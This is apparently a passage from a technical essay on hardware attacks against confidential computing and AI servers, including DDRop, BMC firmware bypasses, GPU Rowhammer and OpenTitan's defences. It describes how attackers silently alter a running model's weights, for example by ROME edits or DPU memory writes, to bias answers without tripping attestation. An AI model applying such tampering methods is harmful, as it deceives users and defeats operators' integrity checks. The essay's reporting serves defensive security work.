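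The WireTap team recommended that open networks stop admitting arbitrary machines. According to the Ritual employee, every network that published a response added some form of admission control or already had it.

### DDRop and other attacks in 2026

In its 2025 reply, Intel made one technical suggestion, which was to use the optional cryptographic integrity mode on its newer Xeon processors. Intel says this mode provides additional protection against aliasing attacks like Battering RAM. *TME-Box* (2024) explains that the processor stores a message authentication code with every 64 bytes of memory and checks it on each read. This detects altered data, but not an old value that somebody keeps in place, because the old value's code is still valid.

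*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that makes writes to DDR5 memory disappear. Its parts cost $159, not counting labour. The board introduces an error into a write command so that the memory module discards the command, then blocks the module's error signal before it reaches the processor. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that this is the first interposer to interfere with DDR5 traffic instead of only listening to it. It works with the memory bus at full speed, whereas the TEE.fail team had to slow the bus down. An attacker needs physical access to the server once, for a few minutes, and can do everything after that in software.

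On TDX, DDRop targets page tables, which map a virtual machine's addresses to physical ones. Intel's firmware clears each new page table by writing empty entries to it. DDRop drops those writes, so the processor uses whatever the attacker left in that memory beforehand. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any physical address.

The team used this access in two ways:

1. They overwrote the settings of a victim's virtual machine, including the flag that puts it into debug mode. Their data decrypted to random noise under the victim's key, so each attempt had a 50% chance of setting the flag. Once it was set, the host could copy out the victim's memory in plaintext. They then restored the original settings, and the victim's attestation status never changed.
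2. They started a virtual machine of their own, with any software they liked, and replaced its recorded launch measurement with that of a legitimate workload. TDX then signed a report that contained the false measurement.

Cryptographic integrity would have prevented the first attack but not the second, in which the attacker only changes data encrypted under their own key. TEE.fail needed a stolen Intel key to forge a report, but an attacker who replaces the launch measurement does not. DDRop also affects SGX and SEV-SNP.

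Here is how the memory protections compare:

| Protection | Listening (WireTap, TEE.fail) | Redirecting addresses (Battering RAM) | Dropping writes (DDRop) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AES-XTS alone | No | No | No |
| AES-XTS with cryptographic integrity | No | Helps, according to Intel | Partly |
| Changing tweak and counter tree, as on PCs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Intel knew the counter tree had this advantage. The 2021 paper's list of attacks that the old engine could detect includes software tricks that stop writes from reaching memory.

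Other attacks from 2026 don't require physical access, so the vendors can't exclude them on that ground. Besides *Mior* and Shen and Qin's extraction of AMD's attestation seed, these include TDXRay, which the essay on confidential computing's "inconvenient truth" describes. The TDXRay researchers reconstructed users' prompts to a language model word for word from outside an encrypted TDX virtual machine by watching which parts of the cache the model's tokeniser used.

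### Proving where a machine is

Since the processors already in use can't be repaired, the most practical remedy is to check who has physical control of the machine. Intel also suggests this, and has published a mechanism for it called Platform Ownership Endorsement. Every TDX report contains an identifier for the machine that produced it. The data-centre operator signs a statement that it controls that machine, and the customer checks the statement along with the report. A key stolen from a server in someone's basement would then be useless, because no trusted operator would have signed a statement for that server.

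When the Ritual employee wrote his post in 2026, Intel had not yet released the software for this, and AMD had announced nothing similar for SEV-SNP. Microsoft's Azure already signs such statements in its own format. Google was reportedly working on one.

Proof of Cloud, a joint effort by several blockchain projects, doesn't need the operator's cooperation. People visit a provider's data centre to confirm that a particular processor is there. They have to do this for each processor, which is slow. A planned second level would use a method from the paper *Proof of Cloud* (2025) to link the CPU's report to one from a TPM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also proposes that organisations endorse machines, arguing that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic.

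The customer also has to make sure the data goes to the machine that passed the check. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research into attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption used for websites. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to a connection. None stopped an attacker from showing the client a legitimate server's report and diverting the client's data to a compromised machine. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

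One reader of the Ritual employee's post asked whether his advice meant that the technology doesn't work and everyone should trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The employee answered that attestation still shows what software is running, and that the operator's signature only fills the gap that interposers exposed. He conceded that neither helps against a government that can give the operator orders. This seems right, but it means customers must again trust the provider, though for less than before. Memory encryption prevents an administrator from copying their data from a desk, so someone has to take an interposer into the building or find another flaw.

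Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025, makes a more modest case for the technology in remarks the post quotes. She calls removing the host from the trust boundary a bad threat model and says the real purpose is to make it technically too expensive for anyone to force a provider to hand over customers' data.

### Whether the hardware will improve

*TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, an essay on the forum of Flashbots, the company behind BuilderNet, responds to WireTap and Battering RAM by arguing that people are judging TEEs by a few products. According to the essay, engineers have long known how to prevent such attacks, but Intel and AMD don't do it because their customers won't give up more than a few percent of performance. The author adds that rigorous research on secure hardware goes into simple, low-cost devices instead, such as bank cards and hardware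 wallets. The author has a stake in the argument because he or she is developing more secure, open hardware.

The essay is right that Intel removed a working defence to save time and memory, but it is less clear that demand will bring the defence back. Chuang and colleagues say that protecting a terabyte of memory without deterministic encryption still needs research, and they expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Simulations in *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) again showed that an integrity tree like the one in early SGX slows memory access substantially, especially for large memories, while AES-XTS hardly slows it. AI servers need a great deal of memory and are expensive to slow down, so their owners may be reluctant to buy the defence.

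The essay also suggests using trusted execution environments as a second layer. In multi-party computation, for example, several computers work on data that stays secret unless too many of them collude. If each computer also uses a trusted execution environment, colluding operators have to break the hardware first. This argument still holds after TEE.fail, though the extra obstacle is smaller than it seemed when people thought an interposer cost $170,000.

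IBM's 4758, a security module from the late 1990s, could detect tampering and erased its keys if somebody drilled into its case or exposed it to extreme temperatures. A whole server is harder to seal because technicians have to open it to replace failed parts, including memory modules. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is adding physical protection to the back of the silicon in its Versal line of programmable chips. A shield there would not stop an interposer, which never touches the chip.

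## Attacks on GPU servers below the operating system

Using an interposer requires physical access to the data centre, but other attacks on a GPU server's memory need only software. An attacker can take over the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that administers the server. In a Rowhammer attack, an ordinary program can open a few rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Either attack can change an AI model after it has passed every start-up check.

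### What a management controller can do

A BMC has its own processor and firmware, and it works even when the server is switched off. Administrators use it to install firmware, change BIOS settings and restart machines remotely. It can also act as the server's keyboard and screen. Because it runs independently of the host's operating system, security software on the host usually can't monitor it.

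NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how its attack team examined a widely used BMC firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI). The team found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits without access to the source code. The firmware compared usernames one character at a time and stopped at the first wrong one, so its response time revealed how many characters were right. It encrypted stored passwords but kept the keys next to them. Its login code copied input into a fixed-size buffer without checking the length, which let someone with no account run their own code.

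The team then used the BMC's virtual keyboard and screen to change the host's boot loader settings and get a command line on the host without a password. Secure boot was off on that machine, but it would not have helped much, because the BMC could also write directly to the flash chip that stores the host's firmware settings. The team confirmed that they could turn secure boot off that way. AMI has since patched the flaws.

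Open-source firmware has had serious flaws too. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, including an authentication bypass.

BMCs are a particular problem for rented servers. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium described Cloudborne, an attack in which one customer of a cloud provider leaves malicious BMC firmware on a server that is later rented to another customer. Reinstalling the operating system does not remove the firmware.

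### Supermicro's firmware check

A BMC is supposed to reject firmware that its manufacturer has not signed, even if the request to install it comes from an administrator's account. This check is the BMC's root of trust. Researchers have bypassed it three times on Supermicro servers.

A Supermicro firmware image contains a table, called fwmap, that lists the regions the signature covers. The BMC hashes those regions and checks the result against the signature. But the table is part of the file under inspection, and an attacker can edit it. Suppose the genuine image consists of a boot loader A and an operating system B:

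| | Genuine image | Altered image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the BMC starts running code | A | The attacker's boot loader |
| Spare space | Empty | Copies of A and B |
| Regions listed in the table | The original A and B | The copies |
| What the BMC hashes | A ‖ B | A ‖ B |

The hash is the same, so the signature is valid, and the BMC then runs the attacker's code.

NVIDIA found this flaw, CVE-2024-10237, in 2024. Supermicro's fix of January 2025 blocked new table entries at the positions that NVIDIA's exploit had used. Goodin (2025) reports in *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* that the security firm Binarly bypassed the fix by putting an entry at a different position. This bypass became CVE-2025-7937. Binarly also found a flaw, CVE-2025-6198, that allows the same kind of attack.

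To exploit the flaws, an attacker needs either administrative access to the BMC or control of the servers that distribute Supermicro's updates. Such an attacker can already do a great deal of damage, and the flaws make the damage last. Goodin compares them to ILObleed, malicious firmware discovered on HP Enterprise servers in 2021, which kept wiping the disks even after administrators had replaced them. HP had patched the underlying vulnerability four years earlier, but the owners of the infected servers had not installed the patch.

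Supermicro told Goodin in September 2025 that it had updated the firmware and was testing affected products. Alex Matrosov, Binarly's founder, could not find the update on Supermicro's website and said the bug was hard to fix.

### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) announced that the company and NVIDIA had jointly shown how an attacker could change a model's answers from below the host operating system. CNN first reported the work in Lyngaas (2026), *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

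The attacker in this scenario already controls the BMC or the data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor. Like other PCIe cards, a DPU can read and write the host's memory without going through the CPU. A circuit called an IOMMU normally limits which addresses each device can reach. In *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, a Turkish retelling of the CNN story, Kalaycı (2026) explains that the attack works only when certain protections are switched off, and that the DPU can then change code and data in the machine's memory.

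After the researchers remotely altered the model's weights, the model gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another test, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay home instead of seeking immediate care. The Taiwanese site yam News reports that the attack takes under a minute and that users notice nothing.

The checks on the model file had finished before the change, so they did not catch it. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium on an "integrity gap" between the file a server verified and the state in memory that produces the answers. This state also includes system prompts and adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise a model). *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) gives Eclypsium's example of an attacker biasing a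 coding model towards writing weak certificate checks.

A change to the weights can be very selective. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, describe a laboratory attack with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a published technique for changing what a model gives as a fact. ROME adds a simple correction to one of the model's weight matrices:

`W′ = W + u·vᵀ`, so that `W′x = Wx + u(v·x)`

Here x is the vector that enters this part of the model. The attacker picks v to match the subject of the question and u to push the answer in the desired direction. With v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 3), the change adds (0, 3) to the output for the input (1, 0) and leaves the output for (0, 1) unchanged. In a real model, v·x for other subjects is small but seldom exactly zero. Someone who tests the altered model on unrelated questions may therefore find nothing wrong.

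NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. The demonstration did need those protections to be off. But an attacker who controls the BMC may be able to turn them off, because a BMC can change BIOS settings, which usually include the IOMMU. Turning off GPU confidential computing unnoticed would be harder, since customers check for it by attestation.

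Eclypsium says a security control is only as good as its configuration, and recommends that AI companies secure the machines that run their models as carefully as the models themselves. According to Geller, the findings show that AI developers need safeguards and that businesses using their models need to exercise oversight. NVIDIA had earlier advised putting BMCs on an isolated network, never exposing them to the internet, installing patches quickly, and logging changes to their firmware and settings.

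Eclypsium has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells a product that continuously scans GPU server firmware, and it announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). But two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible.

### How repeated reads flip bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row regularly, every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory of many workstation GPUs. Opening a row also drains a little charge from its neighbours. A program that opens the same row thousands of times between refreshes can flip bits in a neighbouring row that it has no permission to access.

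*GPUHammer* (2025), from a University of Toronto team, demonstrated Rowhammer on an NVIDIA graphics card, the RTX A6000, more than a decade after researchers learned of the attack on CPUs. GDDR6 chips have a defence that detects frequently opened rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only 16 rows at a time. The team exceeded that limit by opening 23 decoy rows along with the row whose neighbours it wanted to corrupt.

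The Rowhammer attack on Nvidia cards with GDDR6 memory flipped only about two bits in each bank, a section of a memory chip. Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* reports that a single flip cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. One bit can matter this much because of how computers store fractions. In the common 16-bit format, the weight 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110. Flipping the first of these gives 11110 and changes the weight to 32,768, which overwhelms the numbers it is added to.

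Owners of the A6000 could stop the attack by turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data and repairs single bit flips. Osborne (2026) writes in *AI's hidden attack surface* that "no prompt filter or software patch can fix" this flaw, which is true of the memory chips themselves. Many owners leave ECC off. *GPUBreach* (2026) notes that ECC slows these cards by up to 10% and uses about 6% of their memory, and that two cloud providers rented them out with ECC disabled by default.

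### From a flipped bit to control of the server

Three attacks published by May 2026, *GPUBreach*, *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge*, flip bits in the GPU's page tables instead of in the model. The attacker arranges for these tables to sit in vulnerable memory rows, then flips a bit so that one entry points to another page table. The attacker's program can then edit its own permissions and reach all of the GPU's memory. It could use this access to make a careful change to someone else's model, whereas a random flip would only break it.

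All three attacks also took over the host. *GDDRHammer* and *GeForge* worked only with the IOMMU off, but *GPUBreach* worked even with it on. An IOMMU must let the GPU access the buffers it shares with its driver, so the driver stays exposed.

Each of these attacks depended on ECC being off. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) argues that error detection is the only remedy, because no software can stop bit flips in the hardware beneath it. NVIDIA also recommends ECC against Rowhammer.

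*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ECC is not enough. It found that earlier attacks had barely opened a row often enough to flip bits. *GPUHammer* opened its chosen row once in each of the roughly 16,800 refresh intervals in a 32-millisecond window, and the weakest cells on the A6000 flip after about 12,300 openings. *GPUThor* opens the row up to 110,000 times.

Two discoveries made this possible. First, a GPU merges repeated reads of the same row if they come from the same group of threads, so *GPUThor* spreads its reads over different groups and different parts of the row. Second, the memory chip's defence acts only about once every 72 intervals, while earlier researchers had assumed it acted in every one. *GPUThor* therefore hammers hard for five intervals and uses the sixth entirely for decoys.

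| Attack | NVIDIA GPUs | Flips per GB | What the attacker gained | Did ECC stop it? | Did the IOMMU stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *GPUHammer* | A6000 | 16 | A ruined model | Yes | Not relevant, since it stayed on the GPU |
| *GeForge* | A6000 | 18 | Control of the host | Yes | Yes |
| *GPUBreach* | A6000 | 45 | Control of the host | Yes | No |
| *GDDRHammer* | A6000 | 758 | Control of the host | Yes | Yes |
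| *GPUThor* | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,768 to 377,552 | Control of the host | No, as tested on the A6000 | No |

(The flip counts are with ECC off.)

The ECC on these cards corrects one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detects two. A toy code with the same properties stores 0 as 0000 and 1 as 1111. If one bit of 0000 flips, the result might be 0001, which is closer to 0000, so the hardware corrects it. If two bits flip, the result might be 0011, which is equally close to 0000 and 1111, so the hardware can only report an error. If three bits flip, the result might be 0111, which is closer to 1111, so the hardware changes the stored 0 to a 1 without reporting an error.

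Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips and two triple flips across the four cards with ECC off. With ECC on, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000. Each error makes the GPU unusable until somebody resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes in the cloud. After nine such errors in one bank, the GPU reports itself as defective.

The researchers also achieved privilege escalation with ECC enabled. Triple bit flips can go undetected. Even a detected double flip is useful to an attacker, because the GPU takes about ten milliseconds to shut down and the attacker's program can use the corrupted page table in that time. The researchers told NVIDIA on 29 April 2026 and kept the attack confidential until late August at the company's request.

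### Which GPUs are at risk

These are workstation cards, which cloud companies also rent out. The largest models run on data-centre GPUs such as the H100, which use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor. *GPUBreach* reports that, as of May 2026, nobody had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on server GPUs with HBM2 or HBM3. *GPUThor* produced bit flips only in GDDR6.

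NVIDIA's security notice lists the Hopper and Blackwell generations among those that Rowhammer may affect. Lin and colleagues found that the A30, a data-centre GPU with HBM2, merges reads in the same way as the cards they attacked. Their method for avoiding this merging should therefore work on the A30, but it is unknown whether bits would then flip.

The attacker also has to run a program on the same GPU or the same machine. A company that runs only its own software on dedicated GPUs is therefore much safer than one that shares a GPU with strangers.

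### Why attestation misses these changes

Suppose a server hashes a model's weights as it loads them at 9:00 and records the hash in its TPM. At 9:10 a bit in the loaded weights flips. At 9:20 a customer sends a fresh nonce and asks for a report. The TPM signs the nonce and the recorded hash, and both match what the customer expects. The nonce proves that the signature is new, but the report misses the flipped bit because the hash was computed twenty minutes earlier.

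A compromised BMC or DPU can escape notice because each runs its own firmware, which an attestation report on the CPU and GPU may not cover. Measured boot would catch some BMC attacks, such as replacing the host's firmware, because the next start-up would produce different hashes. It would not catch a DPU writing to memory while the server is running. Attesting to the BMC's and DPU's firmware would help, and projects such as OpenPRoT are developing open firmware for server roots of trust. But the measurement has to come from something the attacker doesn't control, and Supermicro's BMCs could not reliably check their own firmware.

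A server could instead keep checking while it runs. Weights do not normally change while a model answers questions, so a program could hash them again every few minutes. An H100 can read all of its memory in a few hundredths of a second, so the overhead should be tolerable. This would catch a random bit flip after the fact. But an attacker who can write to memory at will could also alter the checking program, or restore the correct weights just before each check. Prompts and intermediate results change constantly, so they have no fixed hash to compare with.

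Operators can also watch for signs of hammering by monitoring the number of errors ECC corrects, which NVIDIA's GPUs record. Lin and colleagues saw up to 1,501 flips an hour on the A6000 with ECC off, compared with about one uncorrectable error an hour with ECC on. An operator would therefore probably see hundreds of corrected errors before the first uncorrectable one.

Stojaczyk and Tinoco's company, Stealthium, sells a sensor that traces every program launched on the GPU back to the Python code that launched it. In their laboratory, the sensor detected the ROME attack, which came from a malicious Python module. This kind of tracing would miss a DPU that writes directly to memory, because the DPU launches no program on the GPU. They are also working on detecting changes in the weights themselves, which looks more promising against such an attack.

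If the GPU stored a message authentication code with each block of memory, as Intel's optional integrity mode does for server memory, it would detect the triple bit flips from Rowhammer that ECC gets wrong. It would not necessarily detect a malicious DPU's writes, because a memory controller that accepts a write also computes a new, valid code for it.

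## OpenTitan, an open root-of-trust chip now in shipped products

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip. Google launched the project in 2018, and lowRISC, a not-for-profit engineering company in Cambridge, England, manages it. In March 2026 Google announced that Chromebooks were shipping with the first chip built from the design, called Earl Grey. Anyone can download and read OpenTitan's key manager and signature check, whereas researchers had to reverse-engineer Infineon's key generator and AMD's microcode check before they could find the flaws in them.

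### Why Google wanted an open design

Google began shipping devices with off-the-shelf roots of trust in 2009. Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) calls these parts "black- or gray-box" products, because Google could see little or none of their source code. It was also getting harder to find parts with the right size, functions and cost for Google's products. By 2014 Google had concluded that it needed its own chip. That chip, Titan, is the root of trust for Google's data centres, according to Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*.

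But Google also buys equipment from other companies, which choose their own roots of trust. Dominic Rizzo, who led OpenTitan at Google, recalls in *Open-Source Silicon* that the question behind the project was how to keep buying off-the-shelf equipment and still "maintain a consistent security bar". His answer was an open design good enough for every supplier to use. Rizzo now runs zeroRISC, a company that works on the design, so he has a stake in its success.

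Google made the project public in November 2019 with lowRISC and four other founding partners, including the chipmaker Nuvoton and the disk manufacturer Western Digital. In *OpenTitan* (2019), Google argued that an open design would expose problems early and reduce "the need for blind trust".

### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits for chips

The 19th-century Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wanted the key to be the only secret in a cipher. A user can replace a stolen key in minutes, but replacing a whole system takes years. Publishing a cipher also lets more people look for mistakes in it.

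Much of this applies to a root of trust. A signature check can be public, and so can the formula that derives a device's keys, as long as each device starts from its own secret number. AMD's microcode check broke the principle because it relied on a secret shared by every chip, which is practically part of the design.

The principle has limits because a chip is a physical object, and its design helps an attacker decide where to aim a laser to cause a fault. *SYNFI* (2022), a paper on a fault-analysis tool, acknowledges that attackers can search OpenTitan's published design for weak points and concludes that the chip's designers must verify their countermeasures rigorously.

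Rizzo writes that buyers of proprietary silicon have to trust the vendor's claims, whereas with open silicon "you can verify them". Buyers can check an open design, but they are much less able to check whether the chip in a particular laptop matches it.

### Inside Earl Grey

Earl Grey is a small computer on a separate chip. It can serve as a TPM, among other things. OpenTitan's datasheet lists these main parts:

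| Part | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Ibex processor core | Runs the firmware, using the open RISC-V instruction set |
| 32 KiB of ROM | Holds the first code, which nobody can change |
| 2 KiB of one-time-programmable memory | Holds settings and keys |
| 1 MiB of flash memory | Holds the firmware that can change |
| AES, HMAC and KMAC blocks | Encrypt and hash data |
| OTBN, a processor for very large numbers | Speeds up RSA and elliptic-curve calculations |
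| Key manager | Derives the device's keys |
| Alert handler | Responds to signs of an attack |

At power-on, the hardware lets only code in the ROM run. The ROM finds the next stage, called ROM_EXT, in flash and checks its signature. The ROM_EXT file contains a public key, but an attacker could alter the file, sign it and insert a matching key. The ROM therefore accepts only keys that are also in the one-time-programmable memory.

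Supermicro's management controllers let the firmware file determine which regions they hashed. OpenTitan's signature covers everything in the file after the signature itself, so there is no table of regions to edit. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* describes a further precaution:

`digest = SHA-256(facts read from the chip ‖ rest of the file)`

The facts can include the device's identity number. The file also lists these facts, but the ROM uses the real values from the hardware instead. If a company signs test firmware for one chip, a thief can't make it run on another by editing the number in the file.

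ROM_EXT is the first boot stage that can be updated. It checks the signature on the next boot loader, which checks whatever follows. The "Silicon Creator", the party that set up the chip at manufacture, signs ROM_EXT for the life of the chip. The "Silicon Owner" signs everything after that, and ownership can change.

The key manager starts from a root secret and derives new keys by mixing in facts about the device and its firmware, much as DICE does. It keeps the main keys inside its own circuits, where even the firmware can't read them. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* explains that the owner's keys also depend on a secret installed when the chip changes owners, so a new owner's keys differ from the previous owner's.

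A company selling a used server first signs a command that unlocks ownership. The buyer can then install and activate their own keys. According to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the creator can endorse a new owner but cannot unlock a chip that its owner has locked. Google presents this as a way to avoid needing a second party's signature for every update.

ROM_EXT enforces the lock, though, so someone with the creator's signing key could presumably sign a version of ROM_EXT that ignores it. The chip's certificates include a measurement of ROM_EXT, so attestation would reveal the change, but only if somebody checks the certificates.

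### Making faults harder to exploit

OpenTitan's designers assume that the attacker has the chip on a bench. Their hardened code therefore represents true and false by two numbers that differ in eight bits instead of one:

| Meaning | Value | In binary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 0x739 | 111 0011 1001 |
| False | 0x1d4 | 001 1101 0100 |

According to comments in OpenTitan's *Software APIs*, the values fit in 11 bits so that the processor can load either with one instruction. The developers also made sure that the values are not bitwise inverses of each other, presumably because one crude fault might invert every bit.

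This encoding doesn't help if a glitch makes the processor skip the test itself. The code therefore tests again immediately afterwards. In simplified form:

```
if (launder32(result) == TRUE) {
    CHECK(result == TRUE);
    start_next_stage();
}
```

If the signature is bad, `result` is 0x1d4. A voltage glitch can make the processor skip the first test and enter the block. The second test then compares `result` with 0x739. The values don't match, so the processor runs an illegal instruction that stops the boot. To get past both tests, the attacker needs a second precisely timed glitch.

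`launder32` prevents the compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions, from deleting the second test. Compilers optimize code as if hardware always works, and on working hardware the second test can never fail, so the compiler would remove it. `launder32` returns its input unchanged but passes it through a step the compiler can't analyze, so the compiler can't determine anything about `result`.

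Applying the trick only to the second test would be too late, because the first test has already established that `result` equals TRUE, and the compiler may replace the second test with a comparison of TRUE with itself. The trick also works only with the LLVM compiler, and the developers warn that it "makes no guarantees", so somebody still has to read the compiled instructions.

The best target for a glitch is the end of the signature check, where the ROM compares the value it calculated with the one it expected. *Landing SPHINCS+ on OpenTitan*, a zeroRISC blog post, describes how the ROM builds a 32-bit number during this comparison instead of producing a yes-or-no answer. It mixes in one share of the number with each pair of words it compares, and it needs the correct result to unlock the flash and run the next stage.

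With 4-bit numbers, the shares might be 0011, 0101 and 1000, so the unlocking number is 0011 ⊕ 0101 ⊕ 1000 = 1110. If any pair of words differs, the code sets the result to 1111, which doesn't unlock the flash. If a glitch skips the second comparison, the second share is missing and the result is 1011, which doesn't unlock it either.

The hardware has its own defences. A second copy of the Ibex core executes the same instructions so that the chip can detect a mismatch between the two. The clock runs slightly unevenly and the core inserts dummy instructions, which makes a glitch harder to time. Sensors detect physical tampering and alert the alert handler, which can respond by resetting the chip.

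An attacker might try to silence a sensor by forcing its wire to 0. Each alarm therefore has two wires, which are normally at 0 and 1. If the first goes to 1 or the second goes to 0, the chip treats it as an alarm, so forcing both wires to the same value sets off the alarm.

### Post-quantum signatures in code that can't change

A large enough quantum computer could forge the elliptic-curve signatures that OpenTitan's ROM checks. *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan*, another zeroRISC post, cites a 2023 survey in which experts estimated a 17% to 31% chance that a machine able to break 2048-bit RSA within a day will exist by 2033. Chips made today may still be in use then, so OpenTitan's ROM also supports SLH-DSA, a hash-based signature scheme formerly called SPHINCS+.

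In the basic scheme, the signer hashes a secret number s 15 times in a row and makes the last value public. To sign the digit 3, the signer publishes the value after three hashes. The verifier hashes it 12 more times and checks that the result matches the public value.

Anyone can hash a signature on 3 twice more and turn it into a signature on 5. A second chain prevents this by signing the digit's distance from 15, which is 12 for the digit 3 and 10 for 5. A forger would have to get from the twelfth value of the second chain back to the tenth, which means reversing a hash.

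Signing a second message with such a key can reveal enough values for a forger to sign others, so SLH-DSA combines an enormous number of small keys in trees of hashes. There are enough keys that the signer doesn't have to record which ones it has used. The hash at the top goes into the public key, which takes up only 40 bytes of the chip's memory, including its settings.

The designers considered several alternatives:

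| Scheme | Approximate size of public key and signature | Why they did not choose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SLH-DSA | 8 kB | Chosen |
| LMS, also based on hashes | 2 kB | The signer must never reuse a key, which is easy to do after restoring a backup |
| ML-DSA, based on lattices | 5 kB | Newer mathematics, and no suitable hardware on this chip |
| Falcon, based on lattices | 3 kB | The same, and its code might not fit in the ROM |

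SLH-DSA is the cautious choice because its security depends on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for decades. Secure boot already depends on a hash function. If an attacker could find a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as AMD's or Google's signed firmware, the old signature would be valid for the new file, whatever the signature scheme.

The zeroRISC post cites SIKE as a warning about newer mathematics. SIKE reached the late stages of NIST's post-quantum competition and survived years of analysis before researchers broke it. Unlike ML-DSA, it was not based on lattices, so its failure is not evidence against ML-DSA in particular. But if ML-DSA did fail, a ROM could not be switched to another algorithm the way a browser could.

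A setting in one-time-programmable memory turns SLH-DSA on. The ROM then requires a valid elliptic-curve signature as well as an SLH-DSA one, so that a bug in the new code alone would not let an attacker in. The SLH-DSA check takes about 9.3 milliseconds.

NIST changed a detail of SLH-DSA before publishing the final standard, which altered every signature. The ROM in the first engineering chips implements the earlier version, so it will never accept a standard signature. The production chips implement the final version. A second-generation chip, Earl Grey 2, will add hardware for lattice signatures, and lowRISC (2026) expects design work on it to continue into the first half of 2027.

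### From engineering samples to Chromebooks

The project sent its first Earl Grey design to the factory in 2023 and had working engineering chips in early 2024. Nuvoton began making the production version in February 2025. At the time, Google expected Chromebooks with the chip later that year and data-centre use soon after, but it didn't announce the Chromebooks until 4 March 2026.

Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports that more than 40,000 tests run each night and exercise over 90% of the code and of the planned scenarios. This is good evidence that the chip does what its designers intended. Such tests would not have revealed a mistake like AMD's, where the circuit correctly computed an unsuitable function.

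In March, Google expected to finish bringing the chip into its data centres "later this year". It isn't clear whether that has happened. An undated post by Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, describes the chip in one place as coming "soon" to Google's data centres and in another as already integrated into servers. lowRISC's *OpenTitan*, as it stood in late November 2026, mentions "several Google products and services" without naming them.

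Rivos, a maker of server chips, has also built a version of the OpenTitan design, called Darjeeling, into its own processors instead of putting it on a separate chip.

### The Fraunhofer evaluation

Fraunhofer AISEC tested the engineering and production chips. Its laboratory site is certified at the highest Common Criteria level, but the certificate does not cover OpenTitan. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes an attacker with physical access and very strong capabilities.

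The team etched and milled the packages open to expose the silicon. They located the sensitive circuits by the faint light that switching transistors emit. They tried to extract keys through side channels and to alter the program's execution with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. The targets included the Ibex core, the memory, OTBN and the other cryptographic blocks.

The institute has published little about the results. Its post mentions identifying "key security vulnerabilities" in the introduction but doesn't list any. lowRISC (2026) adds that the work led to "several hardening measures" for later chips and deployments, but it gives no details either, so readers can't tell how far these capable attackers got.

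The evaluation was also less independent than an outside audit. Fraunhofer worked with the design teams at Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, and joined the OpenTitan project as a testing partner in June 2026. Outsiders can in principle repeat the tests, because the project has published a framework with over 230 of them, but they would need suitable chips, and Nuvoton doesn't sell Earl Grey on the open market.

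There is better public evidence about flaws found before manufacture. *SYNFI*'s developers found serious weaknesses in an AES block that had no protection against faults, and contributed countermeasures. lowRISC describes two more cases:

1. Academic researchers examined the generator that supplies random numbers for masking and pointed out a possible side-channel weakness. The project replaced the generator before making the production chip.
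2. Another group used mathematical proof tools on the paired Ibex cores and found a fault that could escape detection. The project fixed that before manufacture too.

MacDonald and colleagues have since set AI agents to look for bugs in open roots of trust.

lowRISC writes that the OpenTitan project is aiming for the top Common Criteria vulnerability score. Infineon's chips had the same score despite containing the flaw behind EUCLEAK, so OpenTitan's published design and repeatable tests may be more useful to a careful buyer than the certificate.

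### What a buyer still takes on trust

The RTL, ROM code, reference firmware and design tests are all public, but most of the steps for turning these files into a finished chip are not public.

| Part | Open? | What the buyer has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital logic and ROM code | Yes | That the chip contains the published version |
| Final gates and layout | Not fully | That the conversion preserved the security features |
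| Clocks, random-number source and attack sensors | Interfaces only | That they work as described |
| Memory and power blocks from the factory | No | That they have no weaknesses of their own |
| Manufacture and initial keys | No | That nobody altered the chip or copied its secrets |

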